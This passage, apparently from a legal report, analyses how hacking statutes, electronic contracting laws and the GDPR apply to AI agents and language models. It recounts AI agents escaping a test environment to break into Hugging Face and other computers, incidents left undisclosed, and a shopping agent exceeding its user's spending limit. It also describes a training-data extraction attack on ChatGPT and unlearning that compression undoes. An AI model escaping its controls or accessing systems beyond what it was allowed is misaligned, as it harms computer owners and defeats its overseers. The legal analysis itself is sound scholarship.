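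It is less clear whether the rule satisfies the knowledge requirement. A defence excuses a defendant even if the plaintiff has proved its claim, whereas knowledge is part of the claim LASST must prove. So although OpenAI can no longer argue that the agents did it and the company did not, it can probably still argue that nobody at the company knew. A court might object that the two arguments often rest on the same facts, and that the legislature cannot have meant to let a developer escape liability by rewording its argument. But the section also preserves arguments about causation and foreseeability, which suggests that legislators wanted to remove one defence and leave the rest of each claim unchanged.

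Another weakness in LASST's case is that LASST itself was not hacked. Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of a computer sue, but Hugging Face has not done so. LASST therefore sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims over business practices that break other laws, but only by plaintiffs who have lost money or property. It says that its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss from a medical association in 2023, so the argument has some support. OpenAI, which calls the suit "completely without merit", can reply that explaining AI incidents is much of what such a group exists to do.

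LASST is seeking an order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers, including through agents. Because it would cover only knowing access, OpenAI might not violate it if agents escaped again without anyone's knowledge.

### California's own suit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. The complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code. Section 3494 lets public officials act against a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares.

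Neither law requires Bonta to prove that someone at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given the decision to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. He also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped. He can leave open which it was under these laws, though the difference could decide a hacking trial.

In the part of the suit that concerns deception, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight that it did not have. Xinhua reports his claim that the company publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. Whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading does not depend on what the agents later did. Deception seems the safer of the two theories, because courts have applied bans on misleading business practices to all kinds of products.

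The nuisance claim is bolder. Bonta argues that the company's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In 2017, a California appeals court accepted a nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI likewise knew that its models could hack. But the lead was still on the walls of homes, whereas OpenAI has since changed how it runs its tests, so it can argue that there is no continuing nuisance to stop.

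Bonta seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations by the number of people misled. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

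Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. A trial judge is unlikely to do so under a general consumer statute.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

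Ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Josh Hawley announced a bill, written with Senator Chris Murphy, to amend the CFAA itself. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes three main provisions:

- An operator faces criminal and civil liability if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer faces the same liability if it fails to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.
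- The US attorney general and the states' attorneys general can prosecute operators and developers that commit hacking offences under the CFAA, or attempt or conspire to commit them.

The operator clause is awkward, at least as reported. Recklessness is a human failing, but the clause seems to apply it to the agent's conduct. If the operator must know that damage will follow, the clause adds little to existing law. Hawley's own outline, which Roll Call reported, would make users liable for reckless deployment, and that version would be easier to apply.

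The developer clause would make much more difference. OpenAI certainly knew that its agents could hack, because it was measuring how well they did so. The whole case would depend on whether its precautions were reasonable, and prosecutors would not have to show that any human intended the break-in. But "should have known" is a negligence standard, and American law seldom punishes negligence with prison, while Murphy has said that executives could face jail. Since most frontier models can now hack to some degree, almost every leading developer would meet the capability requirement. Its criminal liability would then depend on whether a jury, looking back, considered its security reasonable.

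Letting state officials enforce a federal criminal statute would also be unusual. It would allow a state to act when the Justice Department preferred not to.

The table shows how the current laws and the developer clause would probably apply to a company whose agents enter a stranger's computer during a test.

| What the company's staff knew | CFAA, section 1030(a)(2) | California's section 502 | Proposed developer clause |
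|---|---|---|---|
| They had told the agents to enter it | Liable | Liable | Existing offence suffices |
| They saw the agents inside and let them continue | Probably liable | Liable | Liable if precautions were unreasonable |
| They knew of earlier escapes and restarted the tests | Probably not liable | Arguable | Liable if precautions were unreasonable |
| They had no warning of an escape | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable if precautions were unreasonable |

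Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had. A day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described only plans to introduce it. Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026, and it faces the same January deadline as the AI LEAD Act.

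At the Senate hearing, Ohm suggested different changes that would let people sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack, with strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for serious injuries and deaths. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act to help third parties bring claims against AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

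Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help, partly because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. Congress could respect that principle by punishing anyone who recklessly causes an automated system to enter a computer without authorisation. This offence would cover both agents and self-copying programs. It would also cover a student whose badly written script accidentally enters a company's database, and Congress was trying to protect that kind of defendant in 1986.

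### The British and Australian offences

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a broader physical element than the CFAA. A person commits the offence if he "causes a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access" to a program or data, the access is unauthorised, and he knows that it is. He need not gain access. Starting an AI agent counts as causing a computer to perform a function.

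The mental element is at least as demanding. The Act does not require the intruder to have a particular computer in mind, so it covers hackers who attack at random. But the intruder must intend access that he knows is unauthorised, and an engineer who expects her agents to attack practice targets intends only authorised access. Section 3, on impairing a computer, accepts recklessness about the impairment but still requires knowledge that the act is unauthorised. A British prosecutor would therefore have much the same trouble as an American one, made worse because English courts are generally reluctant to attribute a state of mind to a company unless a senior person had it.

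Recent British proposals to reform the Computer Misuse Act would not change what a prosecutor must prove about intent. In 2023 the Home Office consulted on new powers over internet domains and stored data. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers who find and report security flaws. Such a defence would narrow the Act's scope.

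Australia's nearest equivalent is section 478.1 of the federal Criminal Code, which protects data behind an access control system such as a login. The defendant must cause unauthorised access to the data, intend to cause it and know that it is unauthorised. A person causes access if his conduct contributes substantially to it. OpenAI's staff may well have caused the Medicare access in this sense, but they do not seem to have intended it.

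Australian law has an unusual way to establish corporate guilt. A court can attribute intention or knowledge to a company that authorised or permitted an offence, and prosecutors can prove permission by showing that the company's culture tolerated breaking the law or failed to require compliance. Bonta's complaint blames OpenAI's "internal culture", which he says put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. An Australian prosecutor could try to use that allegation in a criminal case, but the outcome would be uncertain because prosecutors have rarely used the culture provisions. Someone must also have committed the physical part of the offence. Under the Code, that person must be an employee, agent or officer of the company, and "agent" there means a legal representative.

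### Results on the four tests

The CFAA plainly covers an engineer who orders an agent to break in, and probably one who watches it happen and does nothing. It probably does not cover a break-in that no human intended. The British and Australian offences have the same gap, though Australia's rules on corporate culture might narrow it. Unfair competition and nuisance law cover more, because they deal with how a company runs its business and describes its safety measures.

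The criminal law is fairly predictable. Bailey's view and Patel's remarks both suggest that a developer whose agents escape without warning is unlikely to face CFAA charges. The civil cases are much harder to predict because courts have not yet decided whether section 1714.46 affects proof of knowledge or whether unsafe testing can be a public nuisance.

The intent requirement still protects people who trespass by accident, as Congress wanted. But Congress also meant the Act to protect computer owners from hackers, and it did not protect Hugging Face's owners. These two aims rarely conflicted in 1986, when a break-in on this scale almost always had a person behind it, but they conflict regularly when an agent can plan its own attack.

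The case for amendment is stronger for agents that break in without instruction than for agents directed by a user, where judges were able to apply the old wording. California had already barred the autonomy defence before the Hugging Face intrusion, and the Hawley and Murphy bill would rewrite the mental element. None of the hacking statutes requires a developer to disclose that its agents have escaped, though some newer AI laws do above certain thresholds.

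## Electronic contracting statutes and AI agents

Hacking statutes fit AI agents badly because a prosecutor has to find a person who intended the break-in. Contract law could have had similar trouble, since a contract is an agreement and a program cannot agree to anything. American legislators dealt with this around 2000 by treating what a machine does as the act of the person who uses it. (Whether an agent may enter a shop's website at all is a separate question for computer misuse law.)

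### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

The main American statute is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote as a model for states to enact. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted it. The commissioners wanted to remove legal obstacles to electronic commerce, such as the more than 2,500 state laws that required people to keep cancelled paper checks. They left ordinary contract law in place.

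Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". The definition covers both a stock-ordering program from the 1990s and an AI model operating a browser. The term is misleading because an agent in law is normally a person who acts for someone else, whereas the official comment calls an electronic agent a tool.

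Under section 14, reproduced in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. An electronic agent and a human can also form one, as when someone orders a book from a website. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comment treats the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. For example, a carmaker places an order when its computer orders parts because stock is low.

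According to the comment on section 14, the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine", so a court does not need to look for an intention in the software.

In 1999, the commissioners assumed that a program could act only within its preset programming, but they foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs "act autonomously, and not just automatically". They wrote that courts could then interpret the definition to recognise the new capabilities. But they gave courts no guidance on whether greater autonomy should make the user more or less responsible.

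The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also covers New York. It bars anyone from denying effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Other law determines when an action is attributable. Article 12 of the 2005 UN convention on electronic communications in contracts protects automated contracts in much the same way, and Article 14 deals with errors people make when typing into an automated system. The convention was in force in 18 countries by 2024.

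Without such a provision, the English High Court held in 2007 that insurers were bound by policies that software had issued automatically, even if the insurers were temporarily unaware of them.

### A $2,000 chair

Omar, who lives in Ohio, tells an AI agent to buy him an office chair for at most $200. A shop offers one for $2,000, or ten payments of $200. The agent mistakes the instalment for the price and orders the chair outright with Omar's saved card. The shop's software confirms the order within seconds.

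Omar and the shop have a contract under section 14 of UETA, although no human on either side looked at the order. UETA applies only if both parties agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that from the circumstances. The price is $2,000, because the page offered that price and the agent accepted it.

The order is also attributable to Omar, whose login and card link him to it. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) quotes the Restatement, an influential summary of American agency law, which makes a user answerable for a program that malfunctions "even in ways unanticipated by its designer or user". In the Restatement's illustration, an owner who has trained a dog to fetch beer on account still has to pay when the dog starts fetching it unprompted.

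Omar next argues mistake. Section 10(2) lets an individual undo an error he makes while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave him no chance to prevent or correct it. He must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. If Omar had typed "10" instead of "1" on a site with no confirmation page, the rule could have helped him. But the official comment limits it to human errors and calls a mistake by an electronic agent a "system error". His lawyer could answer that if the agent's acts are his, its errors should be too, and that the comment does not bind a court. He would probably still lose, because most online shops show a confirmation page, and the agent clicked through one.

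Omar's remaining option is the general law of mistake. An American court may release someone who made a serious mistake if the other side caused it or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Overspending by $1,800 is serious for Omar, but the shop sold an accurately described chair at its advertised price and never saw his limit. He would have a much better case if the shop had hidden the full price on its page, or if the agent had sent the $200 limit with the order.

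Omar's best remedy is probably the shop's returns policy. If the shop charges a 15% restocking fee and he pays $60 for shipping, the mistake costs him $360. If the sale is final and he resells the chair for $1,200, he loses $800. He could try to recover his loss from the agent's developer, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reports that providers manage such risks partly through their contract terms, so he may have agreed to bear the loss himself. Providers also keep logs of their agents' actions, which would at least help him prove that he set a limit.

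He would be better off in the UK or the EU, where consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. That right predates AI shopping agents and does not depend on who made the mistake.

Omar might also have fared better under American law. Virginia also has a related statute for software and other digital information. Under the Code of Virginia's *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents*, a court may grant relief when a deal between electronic agents results from "electronic mistake". A Virginian whose agent bought a $2,000 software licence would therefore have an argument that Omar lacks.

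### Ether at 250 times the market price

The leading case on mistakes in automated contracts comes from Singapore. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that Maxime Boonen, one of its directors, had designed. The software set its prices from other orders on the exchange. Boonen had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders.

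In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but neglected to update the program that placed most of the exchange's orders, so the program stopped placing them. Quoine's system then wrongly calculated that two customers could not cover their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

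In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the programs had formed binding contracts, although nobody knew of the contracts in advance. Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 should have known it. The majority replied that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. It also held that the relevant knowledge is the programmer's, from the time of programming until the contract is formed. For Quoine's argument to succeed, B2C2's programmer, Boonen, would have had to know, or have had reason to know, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his fallback price, and to have set it to exploit such a mistake. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against the unexpected.

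Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) notes that four judges formed the majority. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He concluded that the mistake was obvious.

The majority stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. Boonen had chosen the number 10 himself, so a court could ask him why. Nobody chooses a language model's prices in this way. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* raises the question of whose state of mind should count when such a system makes the contract. The majority's test can still cover a trader who notices that an agent is exploiting errors and leaves it running. If no human notices, Mance's question is easier to apply, because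 it does not require anyone to have foreseen the trade.

### An airline's chatbot and a car dealer's offer

A company's chatbot can also mislead a customer without making a contract. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

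In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

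The ruling does not bind other courts, and Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been a generative model. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless false statement that the customer reasonably relied on, and the tribunal did not decide whether a chatbot can make a binding promise. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) therefore gives the ruling too much weight by presenting it as the moment companies' liability for chatbot statements became clear. Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) more cautiously calls the decision an incremental development from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

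A dispute over an actual offer would test the contracting statutes more directly. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reports that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer for being too generous. A dealer can normally withdraw an offer before the customer accepts it. If the customer has already accepted, attribution makes the chatbot's offer the dealer's own, and to get out of the contract the dealer has to show that the customer knew, or should have known, that the price was a mistake. That is hard to show if the price was reasonable.

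### The UN Model Law on Automated Contracting

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting in July 2024. Its earlier texts had mainly concerned companies' computers exchanging orders and people buying from websites. In its guide to the model law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that AI systems had raised new doubts about whether contracts are valid, because it can be hard to explain an AI system's output or trace it to anyone's will. The earlier texts also assumed that the parties ran their own systems, but many now use systems that other companies design and run.

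The model law confirms that a contract made using an automated system can be valid without human review, whether or not the system is deterministic. Article 7 attributes the system's action as the parties have agreed or, if they have no agreement, to the person who uses the system to carry out that action. An unexpected result alone does not defeat attribution. But attribution only identifies the person behind the action, and other law determines whether that person is liable.

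Article 8 is the most useful addition. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions are met:

- The person using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

Omar might satisfy the first condition, depending on how often such agents misread prices. He would fail the second, because the shop did not know his limit. If the agent had sent the limit with its order, he would probably win. The two customers in *Quoine* would also have had a better argument under Article 8, because the test there is what the other party should have known about the action itself, and it does not focus on the programmer.

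UNCITRAL made Article 8 optional because some of those involved thought existing law was adequate and a special rule might interfere with it. According to the guide, the article departs from UNCITRAL's usual practice of applying the same contract law whatever the medium. The drafters also considered a rule for determining a user's state of mind, but left that to judges.

The UNCITRAL model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a separate Commonwealth text meant to help member countries adopt the UNCITRAL model law and other recent UNCITRAL laws.

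### When an agent departs from its instructions

Attribution seems natural for the carmaker, which programmed its computer to order parts, but less so for Omar, who did not program the agent and told it not to do what it did. If his intention flows from his use of the machine, he intended to spend no more than $200. A human assistant who ignored that limit would not normally bind him, unless he had given the shop reason to think she had authority to spend more. Treating the agent as a tool can therefore leave him worse off than treating it as an employee.

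UETA's drafters had heard a version of this objection. According to TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word*, an early memorandum proposed attributing an electronic agent's operations to its user while allowing defences for lack of authority, malfunction and "unpredictable operation". The final Act does not list these defences. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* revives the idea with the question of whether the agent stayed within the limits its user had set.

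However, the shop cannot see those limits. Courts judge agreement by what each side communicates, and if private instructions could cancel a sale, no shop could safely accept an order from an agent. Omar could have used a card with a $200 limit, or told the agent to ask him before paying. He could also invoke the law of mistake if the shop knew something was wrong.

This is a good answer to the dispute between Omar and the shop, but it does not justify making Omar bear the whole loss. The developer is better able than either of them to stop an agent from mistaking an instalment for the full price. UETA does not address claims between a user and a developer, and the UN model law expressly leaves them to other law.

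### Results on the four tests

The electronic contracting statutes clearly cover AI agents that buy and sell, because the statutes define such agents by the absence of human review rather than by how the software works. They do not cover bad advice like the answer Moffatt received, which fell under ordinary negligence law.

Formation and attribution are highly predictable. A shop can be confident that an order from a customer's agent binds the customer, and a company can expect to be held to its own chatbot's offers. It is harder to predict how courts will treat mistake, especially if they follow *Quoine* and look for a programmer who knew what a language model would do.

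UETA still makes electronic deals enforceable, which is its main purpose, but its consumer protection has aged less well. The commissioners had in mind a person making a mistake while dealing with a merchant's automated system, and they wanted merchants to build in a chance to correct it. Under the official comment, that protection does not apply when the consumer also uses an automated system, even though the consumer may have had even less chance to notice the error.

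Courts can enforce ordinary purchases by AI agents under existing statutes. UNCITRAL proposed new provisions mostly to remove doubt, and made the one that would change outcomes optional. A narrower reform would extend section 10(2) to errors by a consumer's own agent, but merchants would then bear the cost of mistakes they had no part in.

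## Data protection law and language models

The explanatory introduction to the EU's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) says that protection should be "technologically neutral" and not depend on the techniques used, since companies could otherwise escape the law by changing their methods (Recital 15). Like the contracting statutes, the GDPR easily covers companies that build and use language models. But several of its duties assume that a company keeps information about people in records it can look up, correct and delete.

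### A law built around records

The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. People feared that computerised files would lead to secret records, wrong entries and the reuse of data for new purposes, so lawmakers gave them rights to see their files, have mistakes corrected and have some entries deleted. The EU adopted similar rules in a 1995 directive. The GDPR, which replaced the directive in 2018, kept most of its principles and added much larger fines.

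Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A controller is whoever decides why and how to process that data. Processing includes collecting and storing it. Every controller needs a lawful basis for processing, which must be one of the six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR, such as the person's consent.

Suppose Lena, who lives in Linz, wrote under her own name on a public forum in 2014 about her treatment for depression. In 2025 a developer based in Dublin copies the page and trains a language model on it and billions of other pages. The post is personal data and the developer is a controller, so the developer owes Lena duties before training begins.

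### A lawful basis for scraped text

The developer cannot realistically ask everyone mentioned on billions of pages for consent, and it has no contract with Lena, so in practice it has to rely on legitimate interests. This basis requires a lawful interest, a need for the data, and a judgment that the person's own interests do not outweigh the controller's. In 2024 the EU Court of Justice held that a purely commercial interest can qualify, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. The balancing is harder because, although Lena chose to publish her post, in 2014 she could hardly have expected anyone to train a chatbot on it.

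The Higher Regional Court in Cologne applied the GDPR's legitimate-interests test to Meta in May 2025. Meta planned to train its models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram, and a German consumer association asked the court to stop it. The court refused. It accepted that Meta had no equally effective alternative and gave weight to Meta's safeguards, which included removing some identifying details and letting users object beforehand. But this was an interim ruling after a summary review. Meta could also notify its own users, while a developer that scrapes the open web has no easy way to notify the people whose data it collects.

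Lena's post also concerns her health, and Article 9 prohibits processing data about health, religion, political opinions and similar matters unless an exception applies. Legitimate interests are not an exception. Lena may have lost this protection by making the information public herself, but a friend who wrote about her illness could not waive it for her. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive items from the rest, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under the prohibition. Read literally, this ruling makes most large-scale scraping for AI unlawful.

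The Cologne court avoided this result by drawing on an earlier ruling on search engines. It held that the prohibition applies to sensitive data about third parties in Meta's training set only once the person concerned asks for the data to be removed. This solution is practical but has little support in the wording of Article 9.

### False statements about real people

Controllers must keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to correct errors without delay. In a database, they can correct a wrong date of birth by editing one field. A language model has no such field, because it generates the date from probabilities each time and may give different users different dates.

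The Vienna privacy group noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained to the Austrian regulator in April 2024 that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birth date for a public figure. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could block answers about the person but could not correct the date. In March 2025 noyb filed a complaint in Norway because ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The false story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. Later versions of ChatGPT searched the web for his name and stopped repeating the story.

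In 2024 a task force of European regulators rejected the idea that developers can meet the GDPR's accuracy requirement just by warning users about errors. Developers can argue that the GDPR measures accuracy against the purpose of the processing, so a false sentence may break no duty if the model is meant to generate plausible text and users are told to check it. The regulators were right, because people ask chatbots for facts and developers promote them for that use. Data protection law is stricter here than American defamation law, under which similar warnings helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's claim. But the GDPR requires "every reasonable step", and regulators have yet to specify what that includes, for example whether a chatbot must search the web before making any statement about a living person.

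### Erasing someone from a model

If Lena objects successfully, Article 17 entitles her to have her data erased. The developer can easily delete her post from its training files. But whatever the model learned from her post is spread across its parameters and mixed with what it learned from every other page.

The only sure remedy is to retrain the model without the post, which no developer could afford to do for every request. Most developers use filters instead. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Such a filter leaves the model unchanged and affects everyone with the same name.

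Researchers are also developing "machine unlearning", further training that makes a model less likely to produce chosen material. In a 2024 experiment, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After the researchers compressed the models, a routine way to make them cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%, which suggests that the unlearning had suppressed much of the material without removing it.

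### Whether a model contains personal data

Developers need to do this work only if the model itself contains personal data. Whether it does is disputed, much as judges in Munich and London disagreed in copyright cases about whether parameters can contain copies.

In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models store no personal data. It reasoned that a model holds only mathematical relationships between tokens, none of which identifies anyone. On this view, a person has rights over the training files, prompts and answers, but not over the model. A company could also lawfully use a model that its developer had trained unlawfully.

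Technical evidence makes it hard to accept, as a general rule, that language models hold no personal data. In 2021, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini prompted OpenAI's GPT-2 and checked 1,800 outputs that they suspected were copied from its training data. They found 604 copied passages, some with names, phone numbers and email addresses. Two years later, a team that included Carlini asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to emit training text instead, and the team recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. About 17% of the outputs they checked for personal details contained details memorised from the training data.

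Another problem with the Hamburg authority's argument about tokens is that it would also apply to compressed files, which contain only numbers but which nobody doubts can hold personal data. The authority's argument that some extraction attacks take disproportionate effort is stronger, because the GDPR judges whether someone is identifiable by the means that people are "reasonably likely" to use.

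In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chances of extracting that data from it and of obtaining the data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators must judge each model separately, and its developer should have documents to support a claim of anonymity.

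This approach fits the evidence better than Hamburg's but is hard to apply. A model may reliably produce a chancellor's birth date but nothing about Lena. A small firm that downloads the model cannot test whether it produces data about every possible person, yet if it contains anyone's personal data, the firm probably becomes a controller by storing it. Better extraction techniques could also turn an anonymous model into personal data without a change to the file.

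### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR has fared better. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and authorisation by law. The 1995 directive had a similar provision, which people seldom used.

In the leading case, a bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. On SCHUFA's argument, the agency would have made no decision, and the bank could not have explained the score.

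The same reasoning applies to language models. Suppose Lena's bank runs loan applications through one, and a clerk approves 98 of its 100 recommendations without reading the files. Article 22 almost certainly covers this, and Lena can ask for a human to review her case. The bank would normally be responsible for complying because the model's developer, unlike SCHUFA, supplies a general tool and does not know that anyone is using it to assess her.

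She could also ask how the bank reached its decision. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure actually applied to their data. A language model can write a fluent explanation, but it may not reflect what determined the model's recommendation, so a bank that passed it on might not meet this requirement.

### The fine that did not last

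Italy was the first country to act against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and ten days later the Italian regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called the first under the GDPR for generative AI. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the alleged violations included training without a lawful basis, failing to report the data breach and lacking age checks. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

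The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. It ruled on only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. According to PPC Land, the full reasons, published in May 2026, show that the court found Italy had no jurisdiction, but it did not clear OpenAI of the alleged breaches. The GDPR normally gives a company with an EU base a single lead regulator, in the country of that base. OpenAI had no EU base at the time of the breach but set one up in Ireland in February 2024, before the Garante reached its decision.

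European data protection regulators have delayed or limited AI training without issuing fines. Meta postponed its European training for almost a year at the Irish regulator's request. In 2024, after the same regulator went to court, X agreed to stop using some Europeans' posts to train Grok. Regulators have also issued fines. The Garante fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record in its subtitle as "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors", which leaves out the Luka fine and understates what regulators have achieved without fines.

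### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Its best-known AI provision, a new Article 88c, would confirm that controllers may rely on legitimate interests for the "development and operation of an AI system", unless another law requires consent (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Other provisions would allow some sensitive data to remain in AI training sets, narrow the definition of personal data and loosen Article 22.

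The change to the definition of personal data would have had the widest effect. Under the Commission's text, information would not be personal data for a company that could not reasonably identify the person, even if another company could. A developer that bought hospital notes with the names replaced by codes might then have trained on them without having to follow the GDPR. The Commission was responding to a 2025 Court of Justice ruling on such pseudonymised data. But the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, which summarises a joint opinion with the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, objects that the proposal clearly went beyond the court's case law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that it would fragment the application of the law "at the very first step".

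The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, changed course several times. In April 2026 they opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026) reported that a draft of 21 May restored some wording on legitimate interests. Denmark still complained, in the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), that it was "difficult to see any real simplification" for AI. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) made a similar criticism, since the reforms had largely moved into recitals and regulators' guidance, which lack the force of the articles.

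By the time the Council agreed its position on 21 October, the AI provision was back as Article 88bis.

| Subject | Commission's proposal (2025) | Council's position (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Narrower definition | Existing definition, with new rules on pseudonymised data |
| Lawful basis for AI | Article 88c, on legitimate interests | Article 88bis, also on legitimate interests |
| Sensitive data in AI training | A new exception, with conditions | An exception with further safeguards |

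Critics disagree about how much the AI article would change. The EDPB considers it unnecessary because Opinion 28/2024 already allows developers to rely on legitimate interests in some cases. A German commentary, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), also expects little practical benefit because controllers would still have to weigh the interests in each case. But noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's version a "digital expropriation" of Europeans, arguing that it would automatically presume that a company's interest in AI prevails, even over people who were never its customers.

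The difference comes partly from the drafts. The Commission's article kept the balancing test and added an unconditional right to object, whereas noyb reads the Council's version as creating a presumption in the company's favour and merely repeating existing safeguards. noyb probably exaggerates when it describes almost unlimited use. Tomas Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), reports that the lawful basis would still be Article 6, with a right to object. But a presumption would matter in close cases such as Lena's.

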